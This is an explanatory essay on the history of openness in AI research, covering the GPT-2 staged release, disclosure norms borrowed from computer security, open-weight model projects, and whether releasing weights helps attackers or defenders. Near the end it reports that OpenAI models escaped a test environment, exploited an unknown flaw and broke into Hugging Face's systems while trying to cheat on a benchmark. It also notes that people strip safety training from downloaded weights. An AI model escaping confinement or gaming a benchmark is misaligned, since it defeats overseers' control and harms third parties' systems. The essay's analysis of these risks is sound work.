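AI research was very open until 2019. Researchers posted papers before peer review, tested their programs on the same public images and often published their code, and large companies did much the same. In 2019 OpenAI held back a language model called GPT-2 because it feared misuse, which set off the field's first big public argument about withholding a model. Researchers had hardly any measurements of harm to guide them. Both sides borrowed arguments from computer security, where publishing a flaw usually helps defenders, but those arguments fit AI less well.

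### Public papers, images and tools

Physicists had been posting papers on the preprint site arXiv since 1991, and by the mid-2010s most machine-learning researchers were doing the same. A preprint publicly dated an idea within days, so researchers could share it early and still claim credit. Structural biologists mostly waited for journal publication before sharing their results.

In 2009 Fei-Fei Li and colleagues released ImageNet, a collection of millions of photographs that paid workers had sorted into categories. From 2010 they ran a yearly contest. Entrants trained programs on about 1.2 million images, then used them to label other images whose correct labels the organisers kept hidden, much as CASP did with proteins. A program could make five guesses per image, and its error rate was the share of images for which all five were wrong.

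In 2012 a team from the University of Toronto entered the ImageNet image-recognition contest and had an error rate of 15.3 percent, against 26.2 percent for the runner-up. The team trained a neural network, a program that learns by adjusting its weights, on two chips made for video games. It published its method and code, and within a few years nearly all the leading entrants used neural networks. The organisers also had to police the contest, and in 2015 they barred the Chinese company Baidu for a year because its team had used extra accounts to check its results more often than the rules allowed.

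Google released TensorFlow in November 2015, and Facebook released PyTorch in early 2017. Both are free frameworks for building neural networks. They calculate how each weight should change during training and run the arithmetic on graphics chips, so students no longer have to write that code.

### Why companies published

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), observed that researchers at Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu regularly presented their latest work but only sometimes released the code. He thought one reason companies allowed this openness was that it helped them hire. Researchers prefer employers who let them publish, because publishing builds their reputations, and the best young researchers have the most to gain. Lerner and Tirole had explained contributions to open-source software in much the same way.

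Companies also do original research so that their staff can understand and use other people's. Copying an idea takes time, so a company that publishes one still has a head start. TensorFlow could also earn Google money as a complement, as Linux did for Intel, because Google rents out computers on which customers can run it.

None of these reasons requires a company to publish everything. They were strongest while companies made money from advertising, devices or rented computers. Once customers began paying to use the model itself, a company that published the weights would be giving away its product.

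### OpenAI's founding promise and its later reasons

OpenAI started as a non-profit laboratory in December 2015. According to Fortune (2015), its founders were concerned that commercial interests guided much AI research even when companies shared the papers. In its founding statement, OpenAI said that researchers would be "strongly encouraged to publish their work, whether as papers, blog posts, or code" and that it would share any patents with the world.

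Some of OpenAI's founders expected it to become less open. In a January 2016 email, which OpenAI released in 2024, Ilya Sutskever told his co-founders that it would make sense to be less open as they got closer to building advanced AI. On an early mission page, OpenAI promised not to keep information private "for private benefit" but said it expected to need formal processes for keeping some technologies private.

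OpenAI's 2018 charter predicted that "safety and security concerns will reduce our traditional publishing in the future" and that sharing safety research would become more important. OpenAI repeated that prediction in *Better language models and their implications* (2019), its announcement of GPT-2. It has partly followed through on sharing safety research. OpenAI's *Hello World* introduces a blog where its staff post unfinished safety research to get early criticism.

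Commercial interests gave OpenAI another reason to share less. In March 2019 it set up a company that could take investment, and Microsoft invested $1 billion that July. When OpenAI offered the much larger GPT-3 in June 2020, customers could use it only through OpenAI's servers. OpenAI said that sales would pay for its research, that few organisations could afford to run such a large model, and that this arrangement made it easier to respond to misuse. In 2023 it withheld almost all technical details of GPT-4, citing competition as well as safety. Because both motives favoured secrecy, outsiders cannot tell how much OpenAI would have withheld for safety alone.

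### Bostrom's case for and against openness

OpenAI's founding set off a wider debate. Krakovna (2016) noted in *Clopen AI* that even people working on AI safety disagreed about openness, and that many people feared a small group would control advanced AI.

Bostrom expected more openness to do mostly good in the short term, because more people could use existing methods sooner. His doubts concerned AI at or beyond human level. Its developers might fail to make it do what they intended, or the people controlling it might use it only for their own benefit.

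Openness makes it less likely that one company will get far enough ahead to keep the benefits of AI for itself, because everyone can use the same methods. Elon Musk, one of OpenAI's founders, gave this as a reason for the project.

But a closer race leaves the leader less time for safety. In Bostrom's example, a developer needs six more months to design and test controls once its system works. With an eight-month lead, it can do this and still finish first, but if publishing its methods has cut the lead to three months, a less careful rival can overtake it. A small lead also makes it harder for a developer to stay ahead while using controls that make its system slower or less capable.

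Even if openness gave all developers the same methods, those with the most chips and data would still have an advantage. Bostrom doubted some people's hope that many AI systems of similar strength would keep one another in check, partly because developers who share code might copy the same flaw into all their systems.

Bostrom suggested that a project could get most of the benefits of openness by publishing early and closing later. But a developer's promise to share advanced AI is not believable if the developer can close whenever it likes, and OpenAI's later history supports this. Bostrom had far fewer reservations about openness on safety methods and goals.

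Bostrom called his conclusions tentative, and he had no data on how much publication narrows the gap between competitors. Secrecy might not preserve a long lead either. Outsiders soon built an open substitute for AlphaFold 3, though they had a detailed paper to work from.

### Deadlines and patches in computer security

Security researchers had faced a similar problem. In the 1990s, many complained that software makers ignored private reports of flaws, so some posted full details on public mailing lists. This pressured the makers to act but left users exposed until a fix was ready.

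Coordinated disclosure is a compromise in which whoever finds a software flaw usually gives the maker a deadline to patch it. The CERT Coordination Center, an American body that handles such reports, normally allows 45 days. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, allows 90 days, or seven if attackers are already using the flaw, and publishes if the maker misses the deadline. Since 2021, it has usually waited 30 days after a timely patch before publishing the details, to give users time to install the patch.

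The deadline gives the maker a reason to act. Publication shows users why they need the patch and helps other programmers avoid the same mistake. But attackers can compare the old and new code to find the flaw, and some users are slow to install patches, as they were after Heartbleed.

### GPT-2's release in four stages

GPT-2 wrote text by repeatedly predicting the next word. OpenAI trained it on eight million web pages linked from Reddit posts that users had rated well. The largest version had 1.5 billion parameters, or weights. It could continue a news article or a story for a page or more, although it sometimes drifted off topic or described fires burning under water. On familiar topics, about half its attempts were reasonable.

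In February 2019 OpenAI published a paper on its language model GPT-2, along with the smallest version of the model and code for generating text with it. It withheld the larger versions, the training data and the training code because it worried that people would use the model to produce fake news, spam and abuse, or to impersonate others. OpenAI knew that some researchers could reproduce the work, but hoped to limit how many did so at first and give the field time to discuss the risks. It then moved to staged release, publishing larger versions in steps while watching for misuse.

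| Date (2019) | Largest public version | What OpenAI reported |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million parameters | Larger versions could be misused |
| May | 355 million | Many groups could already train a similar model |
| August | 774 million | More than five groups had replicated GPT-2 |
| November | 1.5 billion | No strong evidence of misuse so far |

Between releases, four universities and research centres studied the larger versions of GPT-2 under agreements with OpenAI. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), OpenAI's report on the process, says the stages were mainly meant to allow time for such analysis. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) later proposed that a neutral board should choose who gets early access. Auditors would then have less reason to fear losing access for reporting unflattering findings.

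A staged release also fails if the model's weights leak before their planned release. In 2022, Stability AI first offered its image generator, Stable Diffusion, only through a hosted service, but the weights leaked 12 days later, as Solaiman recounts.

Reactions to the GPT-2 decision were sharply divided. In the online magazine The Gradient, *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* called the decision the end of OpenAI's "love affair with open source". A second essay there, *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model*, argued that AI research could not continue sustainably unless developers considered misuse before releasing models. *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019) argued for release. In security, a zero-day is a flaw that attackers can use before a fix exists.

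In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) traced much of the dispute to computer security. OpenAI had called its policy an experiment in "responsible disclosure", an older name for coordinated disclosure. Richard Socher, chief scientist at Salesforce, at first criticised the delay because he thought such models were not dangerous. When his own team published one, he accepted that they were dangerous and argued that researchers therefore needed access to them, as in security research.

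### The Brown students and the Grover team

In August 2019 Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, master's students at Brown University, published their own full-size version of GPT-2. *OpenGPT-2* (2019), which they wrote with two colleagues, states that neither student had worked on language models before. They rebuilt the training data from Reddit links and adapted published code from another model, Grover. Google provided the computing, which would have cost about $50,000 at cloud prices. On most tests, their model predicted text about as well as the original.

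The researchers who replicated GPT-2 concluded that a great many people could do the same, so withholding the model achieved little. That somewhat overstates the case, because they had OpenAI's paper, Grover's code and Google's computers. The model was easy to copy partly because others had shared their work and resources.

Other groups had also chosen to wait. When OpenAI released the third version that August, nobody had published a full-size model, although OpenAI knew of replications. AI21 Labs had released only a small version of its own text generator. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich who said he had replicated GPT-2, had decided against publishing after discussing it with OpenAI and others. The delay lasted about six months and ended when one group disagreed with waiting.

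Researchers at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI built Grover, a model that writes fake news, to study how to detect it. They found that Grover was also the best detector of its own articles, with 92 percent accuracy compared with 73 percent for the best alternative. They saw this as a reason to give defenders the model.

The Grover team also released its model in stages, though people often contrast its choice with OpenAI's. It published the code first and gave the largest model's weights to researchers who emailed, then released those weights to everyone some months later. Meanwhile, anyone could try a full-size Grover on a public website. A blog post, *Testing The Limits of Grover The Neural Fake News Detector*, compared this to a back door into the full-size GPT-2. Rowan Zellers, who led the project, was not satisfied with leaving such decisions to each team.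 In *Why We Released Grover*, Zellers (2019) suggested that reviewers could study a smaller version of a risky model and vote on whether to release the rest.

### Detection and misuse

In one group of readers, 72 percent judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83 percent for real *New York Times* articles, though a person had picked out some of the better GPT-2 samples. Readers found the full version only slightly more credible than the 774-million-parameter version, rating it 6.91 rather than 6.72 on a ten-point scale. This small difference made OpenAI more willing to release the full version.

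OpenAI's detector recognised about 95 percent of the full model's text. If it also wrongly flagged 5 percent of human posts, then on a website with a million posts, 10,000 of them machine-written, it would flag about 9,500 machine-written posts and 49,500 human ones.

- machine posts flagged: 0.95 × 10,000 = 9,500
- human posts flagged: 0.05 × 990,000 = 49,500

About five of every six flagged posts would come from people. OpenAI estimated that a practical detector would need to be 99.9 to 99.99 percent accurate.

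By November 2019 OpenAI had seen people discuss using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but had found no strong evidence that anyone had done so. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies had shown that further training could make the model write propaganda for four extremist ideologies. In another demonstration around the same time, Max Weiss, a Harvard student, used a released version to submit 1,001 fake comments to a government consultation on health insurance in Idaho, then told officials so that they could remove them.

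The evidence suggests that GPT-2 caused little harm in 2019, but it can't show whether the delay helped. OpenAI acknowledged that it could not know about every threat, and it published its November report on the day it released the full model.

### What decides whether publication helps attackers or defenders

Shevlane and Dafoe replaced the general appeal to computer security with a list of factors. The first is counterfactual possession, the chance that an attacker or defender would get the knowledge without publication. Attackers might discover it themselves or learn it from one another. Defenders might already know it, in which case publication does little for them.

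The next factor is whether attackers can absorb and apply the work, which requires them to notice it, understand it and have whatever else they need. Together, these two factors mean that publication helps moderately skilled attackers most. Suppose 5 percent of unskilled attackers could use a published result and none would have discovered it without publication. Among moderately skilled attackers, 80 percent could use it and 10 percent would have discovered it. All the experts could use it, but 90 percent would have discovered it anyway. Publication therefore makes the result usable by an extra 5 percent of the first group, 70 percent of the second and 10 percent of the third.

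Who benefits also depends on what a developer publishes. A new idea in a paper mainly helps experts who had nearly found it. Code helps less skilled people, and weights help those who cannot afford to train a model.

The other factors concern defence. Publication may bring in more people to look for a solution, but there may not be a good one. For example, scientists have no vaccine against HIV despite decades of research. Even a good solution can be expensive to spread. In 2003 the computer scientist Matt Blaze published a way to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key, and the only complete remedy was to replace the master-key system in each building.

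| Factor | Software flaw | Text generator such as GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Would attackers get it anyway? | Often, since others are looking for flaws | Some governments could build one, but most spammers probably could not |
| Would defenders get it anyway? | The maker may not know about the flaw | Large platforms employ AI researchers and already know the threat |
| Can attackers use it? | Easily, if someone publishes attack code | Easily with the weights, less easily with only a paper |
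| Who will look for a solution? | The maker, and often outside experts | Platforms and researchers, with nobody clearly responsible |
| Does a solution exist? | A patch usually removes the flaw | Detectors make mistakes, and attackers can learn to evade them |
| What does it cost to spread? | Little, if updates install automatically | A lot, if readers and institutions have to change their habits |

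Attackers who use AI often exploit ordinary social habits, which are harder to fix than code. In 2019 criminals used an artificial voice to impersonate a company's chief executive on the phone. They succeeded because people recognise one another by voice, a habit nobody would want to give up. Software might detect such fakes, but only if someone monitored private calls and tolerated false alarms.

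Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing risky AI research will make misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does. Their narrower point, that AI researchers cannot assume publication will work out as well in their field as it does for software flaws, is well supported.

### Objections to the framework

Researchers sometimes defend publishing risky work by arguing that another group would soon publish the same thing. Shevlane and Dafoe deliberately leave this out of the calculation and want researchers to ask what rule the whole field should follow. This makes sense if the field can agree on a rule, but a laboratory that cannot influence the others may gain only a short delay by holding back. The GPT-2 case offers some support for both views.

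The comparison may also overstate how well patching works in software. Many companies did not know they had Log4j, so they did not install the free patch. Still, a correct patch fully protects anyone who installs it against that flaw, and people who read online news have no comparable protection.

Some AI problems resemble software flaws. If a researcher finds a prompt that makes a hosted model give dangerous instructions, she can tell the developer privately, and the developer can change the model for every user at once. Coordinated disclosure should work fairly well in such cases, though it would not fix copies that people had already downloaded. Models that find software flaws are harder to classify. Programmers can patch the flaws these models find, but developers now restrict access to the most capable models.

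The framework also leaves out every benefit of publication except security. By July 2019, for example, programmers could use a code-completion tool built on GPT-2. Openness also lets outsiders see what AI laboratories are working on. Shevlane and Dafoe acknowledge that publication could therefore be worthwhile even if it made misuse somewhat worse.

Critics also objected at the time that GPT-2 was too weak to justify the concern, because its text was too hard to steer for a disinformation campaign. Shevlane and Dafoe reply that researchers should judge both the current model and the models likely to follow from the work. By the end of 2019, Grover and a Salesforce model could both write an article to fit a given title.

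## Open-weight models since 2021: who builds them and what is shared

OpenAI eventually released all of GPT-2 but did not release GPT-3's weights. Volunteers set out to build an open substitute, and a much larger group of researchers later did the same using a French state supercomputer. Companies have since released most of the strongest open-weight models. They usually do nearly all the work themselves and don't share the training data. Outsiders collaborate mostly on datasets, tests, software and adapted versions of models they did not help train.

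### EleutherAI's volunteers

EleutherAI began in July 2020 as an attempt to replicate GPT-3 and release the result for free. Phang, Bradley and colleagues recall in *EleutherAI* (2022) that most early members were software engineers, hobbyists or researchers from other fields. They worked on the chat platform Discord, where anyone could follow nearly all the discussions and join in. By early 2022 they had released a model with 20 billion parameters, about a ninth as many as GPT-3. It was then the largest English language model that anyone could download.

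The volunteers could not train such models on their own computers. A Google research programme, the cloud company CoreWeave and others gave them computing time or money.

EleutherAI also published the Pile, an 800-gigabyte collection of training text, and a program that tests different language models in the same way. An EleutherAI researcher told Linåker and colleagues that thousands of users now depend on the testing program. Work on it closely resembles open-source software development, because someone with an ordinary computer can add one test without touching the rest. EleutherAI's staff have the final say over changes so that a new feature doesn't break other people's work. Their program for training models attracts few outside contributions because few people have the expertise.

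Working in public had drawbacks. Volunteers lost interest and left tasks unfinished. Other researchers could take ideas from the discussions and publish them without credit, a risk the group decided to accept. Members reviewed the dangers of a model before releasing it, but they could not review everything that people wrote in an open chat.

### BLOOM and the French supercomputer

BigScience, the project behind the language model BLOOM, was partly inspired by the Human Genome Project. It grew out of talks between Thomas Wolf of Hugging Face and the managers of Jean Zay, a French public supercomputer. Akiki, Pistilli and colleagues (2022) report in *BigScience* that more than 1,200 people registered and that the organisers could trace direct contributions to 365 of them. The contributors lived in 38 countries, and most were probably unpaid.

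They divided into 30 working groups, which covered law and ethics as well as engineering, and tried to decide by consensus. But the supercomputer was available only for a fixed period, so groups that should have waited for one another's results had to work at the same time. Hugging Face assigned staff to meet the deadlines. According to Linåker and colleagues, between 12 and 45 of its employees worked on the project full time, and its chief scientific officer could make the final decision. An EleutherAI researcher told them that running research by committee was slow and produced compromises more than agreement.

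Akiki and colleagues concede that a much smaller team could have trained a multilingual model. But they wanted linguists, lawyers and speakers of many languages to help shape BigScience's model, which a small engineering team would not have achieved. They also doubt that the project would have succeeded without Hugging Face's staff.

A French government grant paid for the computing used to train BLOOM. Training took about three and a half months on 384 chips, or 1.08 million chip-hours (Le Scao, Fan and colleagues, *BLOOM*, 2022). At two dollars per chip-hour, the rate the Olmo developers used for newer chips, that would cost about $2.2 million.

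BLOOM came out in July 2022 with 176 billion parameters, slightly more than GPT-3, and handled 46 human languages. Newer models soon overtook it, partly because of a finding that came too late to change its size. While BLOOM was training, researchers at DeepMind showed that the same amount of computation would produce a better model with fewer parameters and about 20 training tokens for each. BigScience responded by adding 25 billion repeated tokens, but the total of 366 billion was still only about two per parameter. The largest version of Meta's LLaMA, released seven months after BLOOM, had 65 billion parameters and about 21 tokens for each.

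The project's methods stayed in use longer than its model. Linåker and colleagues report that contributors took code and techniques to companies such as Mistral and Cohere. Other contributors started BigCode, a similar project for models that write software.

### OLMo and its funders

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit in Seattle, began releasing its OLMo models in 2024. Its own staff build them, so OLMo is less of a public collaboration than EleutherAI or BigScience. But Ai2 shares more than almost any company does, including the training data, the code and the intermediate checkpoints described earlier.

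Interconnects' *Farewell Ai2*, by a departing member of the team, describes Ai2's models as influential although they performed far from the frontier. One outside group traced odd failures to tokens that had rarely appeared in training, and an Ai2 researcher told Linåker and colleagues that this finding had helped improve later models. Ai2 therefore benefited from openness, much as worm researchers did when they shared unfinished gene maps.

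Money is a constant difficulty. The National Science Foundation promised $75 million and Nvidia $77 million in cash and equipment over five years for an Ai2 project to build open models for science, according to Jon Peddie Research. In 2026 Ai2's chief executive left, and GeekWire counted at least ten former staff who had joined Microsoft, including the core of the OLMo team. Ai2's chairman said a charity could hardly compete with companies that spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a frontier model, according to 陳's Chinese-language news article *開源AI在美國涼了！Ai2大砍投入資金 核心團隊幾乎全員投奔微軟*.

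On 30 November 2026, Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro* announced five more fully open models for researchers with modest computing power. The largest has 2.7 billion parameters, compared with 32 billion for the largest Olmo 3 model.

### LLaMA's leak and Meta's change of course

In February 2023, Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA models to researchers who applied. About a week later, someone posted a download link on the message board 4chan, and Meta could not recall the copies. Within weeks, a programmer had made the smallest version run on a laptop, and a Stanford group had turned it into a chatbot for less than $600.

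Meta allowed commercial use of Llama from the second version, in July 2023, but companies with more than 700 million monthly users had to ask for a separate licence. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said that selling access to models was not the company's business and that Llama would improve as more people built on it. A Meta employee told Linåker and colleagues that people had downloaded Llama and its derivatives about 650 million times and published about 60,000 adapted versions. The licence also kept some people out, including a researcher at the Chinese company Ant Group who said he could not apply because his identity showed that he was in mainland China.

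In April 2026 Meta released Muse Spark, the first of a new family of models, without its weights. It returned to open weights in August with a separate model, Muse Glimmer. People who had downloaded Llama could keep using it, but they could not make Meta publish a successor. Tan and colleagues had warned that a company can stop releasing models or tighten its licences at any time. Linux developers are less vulnerable to one company's change of plan, because many employers pay for the work and anyone can continue from the latest code.

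### DeepSeek, gpt-oss and Kimi

The Chinese company DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025 under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use and change the model for almost any purpose. R1 performed about as well as OpenAI's best public reasoning model on several tests of mathematics and programming. DeepSeek said the final training run for V3, the model R1 is built on, cost $5.6 million, excluding earlier research and experiments.

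DeepSeek also published detailed reports on its methods but did not release the training data. According to Linåker and colleagues, teams at Hugging Face and Ant Group then tried to reproduce R1 and share the missing components. Their work was collaborative, although DeepSeek did not organise it.

In August 2025 OpenAI released two models called gpt-oss, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. Their licence is as permissive as the Apache licence, but OpenAI did not publish the training data. In July 2025 Moonshot AI, a company in Beijing, released the weights of Kimi K2, which has about a trillion parameters. It followed this with Kimi K3 in 2026.

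### Why companies and governments give models away

Nvidia has the simplest motive, since it sells chips and a good free model gives more people a reason to buy them, just as a free operating system helps Intel sell processors. Nvidia builds open models and has invested in several American startups that do the same, including Reflection AI and Poolside, according to Mint's *The race to build an American alternative to cheap AI from China*. In July 2026 it signed an open letter urging policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions" on open models. The leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic replied that they broadly supported open models but that some people could misuse them. Each side's position fits its business. Nvidia profits from any model that needs chips, while OpenAI and Anthropic mainly sell access to closed models.

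A company that trails the leaders loses less revenue by releasing its model's weights, because fewer customers would have paid for the model. Free weights can bring it users, recruits and attention, and they put pressure on the leaders to lower prices. Chinese companies have another reason to release weights, since foreign customers may be reluctant to send data to servers in China but can run a downloaded model on their own computers. Foster uses "strategic market openness" for releases that serve a company's market position. He adds that even partial openness can help other companies learn and catch up.

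Governments want the rest of the world to build on their country's models. The US AI Action Plan of July 2025 encouraged open models partly because they could become global standards. Smaller countries worry more about dependence and language. AI Singapore, a public programme, covers 13 Southeast Asian languages and dialects. A German researcher told Linåker and colleagues that Europe needs shared models because it has no company as large as DeepSeek. Yet Tan and colleagues observe that European countries long divided their public computing among so many national models that no project had enough to build a frontier model.

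### What 14 projects reveal about motives and control

Linåker and colleagues interviewed 17 developers from 14 open language-model projects for their 2025 study. They started from the 250 most downloaded adapted models on Hugging Face, then added community projects that this search missed. At least two researchers examined each transcript and agreed on its main themes.

The developers gave social, economic and technical reasons for taking part. Many wanted to include neglected languages. One member of Masakhane, a volunteer group for African languages, recalled that African researchers could not afford datasets of their own languages. Others hoped to find a better job, save money by adapting an existing model, or make research easier to reproduce. Apart from the emphasis on language, these motives resemble those of open-source programmers.

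The study describes five ways of running a project:

- one company, as with Meta's Llama
- one research institute, as with OLMo
- several institutes sharing a grant, as with Germany's OpenGPT-X
- volunteers backed by a non-profit organisation, as with EleutherAI
- volunteers backed by a company, as with BLOOM

In most of these projects, a small group controlled the training, which requires scarce skills and expensive chips. Outsiders could do more once the weights were public. For example, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence published a dataset for the later stages of training, and within three months other developers had used it on more than 130 models.

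Such contributions rarely go back into one shared model. Earlier research cited in the study found that people work intensively on a new release and then move to the next one. Tan and colleagues add that user feedback, which could improve a model, stays with the many separate companies that run it. Linux developers, by contrast, can merge a repair into the official version.

The interviews are good evidence of how these projects work, but not of how common each arrangement is. Interviewees have some reason to mention public-spirited motives first. One of the four researchers worked at Hugging Face, which led two of the projects. The sample was also drawn mainly from popular models, so it leaves out those that failed.

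### The dispute over the name "open source"

The Open Source Initiative's October 2024 definition of open-source AI lets developers describe their training data instead of publishing it. The description must be detailed enough for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. As with open-source software, the licence must allow use for any purpose.

Critics, including some veteran open-source programmers, objected that the data are part of a model's source. Someone who has only a description of the data cannot check what a model learned or repeat its training exactly. Defenders replied that developers often have no right to republish their data, and that medical records should stay private in any case. They also said a stricter rule would leave only a few small models that qualified.

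EleutherAI's experience suggests that publishing training data is legally risky but still possible. In 2023 a Danish anti-piracy group got a hosting site to remove a collection of nearly 200,000 books that was part of EleutherAI's dataset, the Pile. Publishing the data had made the infringement easy to find, which gives other developers a reason to keep their data private. In 2025 EleutherAI and its partners published a new collection made only of openly licensed and public-domain text. They used it to train two seven-billion-parameter models, which performed about as well as Meta's early models of the same size. Nobody has yet shown that there is enough such text to train a frontier model.

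| Model | Built by | Training data | Licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-NeoX-20B (2022) | EleutherAI's volunteers | Published | Permissive |
| BLOOM (2022) | BigScience | Documented, partly available | Bans some uses |
| Llama 3.1 (2024) | Meta | Private | Limits some users and uses |
| DeepSeek-R1 (2025) | DeepSeek | Private | Permissive |
| gpt-oss (2025) | OpenAI | Private | Permissive |
| Olmo 3 (2025) | Ai2 | Published | Permissive |

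BLOOM was developed openly but does not meet the definition, because its licence forbids certain harmful uses. DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss have suitable licences but do not meet the definition's data requirements. Tan and colleagues say that weights alone provide "only the finished artifact". That description fits most company releases, although weights are far easier to alter, through further training, than an ordinary finished program.

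### The genome budget and AI spending

The American share of the Human Genome Project cost $2.7 billion in 1991 dollars. Consumer prices have since risen roughly 2.4 times:

$2.7 billion × 2.4 ≈ $6.5 billion

Few AI companies publish their training costs. The research group Epoch AI estimated that xAI spent roughly half a billion dollars to train Grok 4, a frontier model of 2025. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta together planned about $725 billion in capital spending for 2026, Tom's Hardware reported after their first-quarter results.

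| Item | Approximate cost | Compared with the genome project |
|---|---|---|
| Final run for DeepSeek-V3 | $5.6 million | 1/1,200 |
| Training run for Grok 4 | $0.5 billion | 1/13 |
| Human Genome Project, US share | $6.5 billion | 1 |
| Four companies' planned capital spending, 2026 | $725 billion | 110 |

The genome budget paid for 13 years of work, including salaries and equipment, while an estimate for a training run covers mainly the computing for one successful attempt. Epoch AI calculated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research computing in 2024, most of it on experiments rather than the final runs of released models. That one year of computing cost nearly as much as the American genome effort.

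The four companies' capital spending buys buildings and equipment that last for years, and that they also use to store customers' files, sell advertising and run other firms' software. Unlike the genome project's funders, the companies expect to earn the money back. Governments could clearly afford one frontier training run. Keeping up with the frontier would be much harder, because BLOOM was out of date within a year, whereas the genome sequence stayed useful after 2003.

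### How far open models lag, and who earns money

Researchers measure how many months open models lag behind closed ones by finding when a closed model first reached an open model's score. In October 2025, Epoch AI applied this method to an index that combines many tests and found an average lag of about three months. This estimate may be too low, because developers can tune a model to well-known tests and companies use their best models internally before selling them.

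In a September 2026 comparison, the closed model Claude Opus 5.5 led an index from the company Artificial Analysis with 58 points. The Chinese company Xiaomi claimed 46.3 for its open-weight MiMo-V2.6-Pro, ahead of two other Chinese models, GLM-5.3 with 45 and Kimi K3 with 44. The gap of about 12 points doesn't convert directly into the number of months Xiaomi's model is behind, since scores rise faster in some periods than in others.

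Open models earn even less than their share of use would suggest. Frank Nagle, who had helped estimate the value of open-source software, studied the market with Daniel Yue in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (2025). They used data from OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to many different models. Closed models handled about 80 percent of the tokens and cost about six times as much per token. With the price of open models set at 1, their share of revenue is:

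(20 × 1) / (20 × 1 + 80 × 6) = 4 percent

OpenRouter's customers are mostly programmers who compare models, so they may not be typical. The data also exclude people who run models on their own machines. Ollama's *all aboard open models* (2026) reports that 8.9 million developers use its software to run models this way, but the company published that figure while announcing that it had raised $88 million. Downloads are an even rougher measure of use, because one program may download the same model many times. Chinese open models had 17.1 percent of downloads worldwide and had overtaken American ones, according to a study by MIT and Hugging Face that 陳 cites.

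Demand has probably grown since Nagle and Yue collected their data. Mint reports that many companies turned to Chinese open models in the following year as their AI bills rose, and that OpenAI and other American companies cut some prices. Customers can therefore gain from open models even if they keep buying closed ones. But those savings don't pay for the next open model, so its developer still needs another source of income, such as chips, advertising or a public grant.

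## Whether releasing model weights helps attackers or defenders more, 2023 to 2026

Open weights save customers money, but a developer that publishes them can't choose who downloads them. Since 2023 researchers, companies and governments have argued about whether releasing weights helps attackers more than defenders. At first there was little harm to measure, because open models were too weak to add much to what attackers could already do. It is now less safe to assume this in computer security. In biology the best experiment found little effect, but it tested models from mid-2025.

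### Why a repair may not reach a released model

When Linux developers fix a flaw, most users want the new version because it protects them. If a model's flaw is that it helps criminals, a repaired version protects people other than the model's users. A criminal who already has the old weights has no reason to replace them, and honest users may also keep an old version they have adapted to their own work.

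Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but anyone who has the weights can weaken those refusals with further training. *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, by Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, reports that this takes little skill or money. By September 2025, people had posted thousands of models on Hugging Face with the safeguards deliberately removed.

A downloaded model also comes without the filters and monitoring of a hosted service. Hosted models can fail too, and thieves might steal their weights, but the developer can at least correct the copy everyone uses.

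### The case for caution and the marginal-risk reply

Elizabeth Seger and colleagues argued in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) that some general-purpose models would soon be too dangerous to release openly, at least at first. They accepted that open release lets outsiders find problems, speeds up useful research and spreads control over AI. But they thought developers could get many of these benefits in other ways, such as giving researchers special access, paying people who report flaws and letting more people influence decisions. They wanted developers to assess a model's risks before releasing it and to begin with narrower access.

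Waiting too long is usually easier to correct than releasing too early, because a developer cannot withdraw a model's weights once it has published them. But researchers without access to the model might lose time during the delay, as those who studied Celera's genes did.

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues replied in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024). They agreed that developers cannot recall weights or monitor how people use them. Their complaint was that many warnings described what a model could do without asking what attackers could do already. They proposed measuring marginal risk, the harm a release adds beyond what existing tools and information allow, in six steps:

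1. Describe the threat, including who would attack whom and how.
2. Estimate the risk that exists without open models, counting web search and closed models.
3. Identify the defences that already exist.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk, given those tools and defences.
5. Ask how easily defenders could deal with the added risk.
6. State the assumptions and what remains uncertain.

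A model can write a convincing fraudulent email in seconds, but criminals already write such emails, and mail services block many of them by checking the sender and the links. If those checks stop well-written frauds as often as clumsy ones, better prose adds little risk, though the model may add much more if it also lets criminals research each victim with little effort.

Kapoor and colleagues used the framework to review earlier studies of seven kinds of misuse and found that most had skipped some of its steps. Studies of biological weapons, for instance, had not shown that a model gave people more information than they could find online. In cybersecurity, they judged the added risk low at the time, partly because defenders could use the same models to find flaws first. They found clearer harm from image models, which people were using to make sexual images of others without their consent.

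Their cybersecurity finding is now the most out of date. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped a test environment, exploited a previously unknown flaw and broke into Hugging Face's systems while trying to cheat on a benchmark, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026). The attack shows that AI can now greatly increase an attacker's abilities, although it doesn't show what open models could do, because the models involved were closed. An open model with the same skill would make those abilities available to everyone. The six steps are still useful, because they compare a model with whatever tools exist at the time.

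### How far open models lag on cyber tasks

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, estimated in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) that open models were about four to eight months behind the best closed ones. That estimate was for general ability, and the lag in hacking may be longer. The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions* reported in July 2026 that even recent open models such as Kimi K3 were far behind leading Western models on cybersecurity tests.

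The claim that open models add little cyber risk may therefore still have been true that summer, but only because open models were behind closed ones. A lag of months can't justify a permanent policy, but it does give defenders time to find and fix flaws before attackers can download a tool that finds them.

### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

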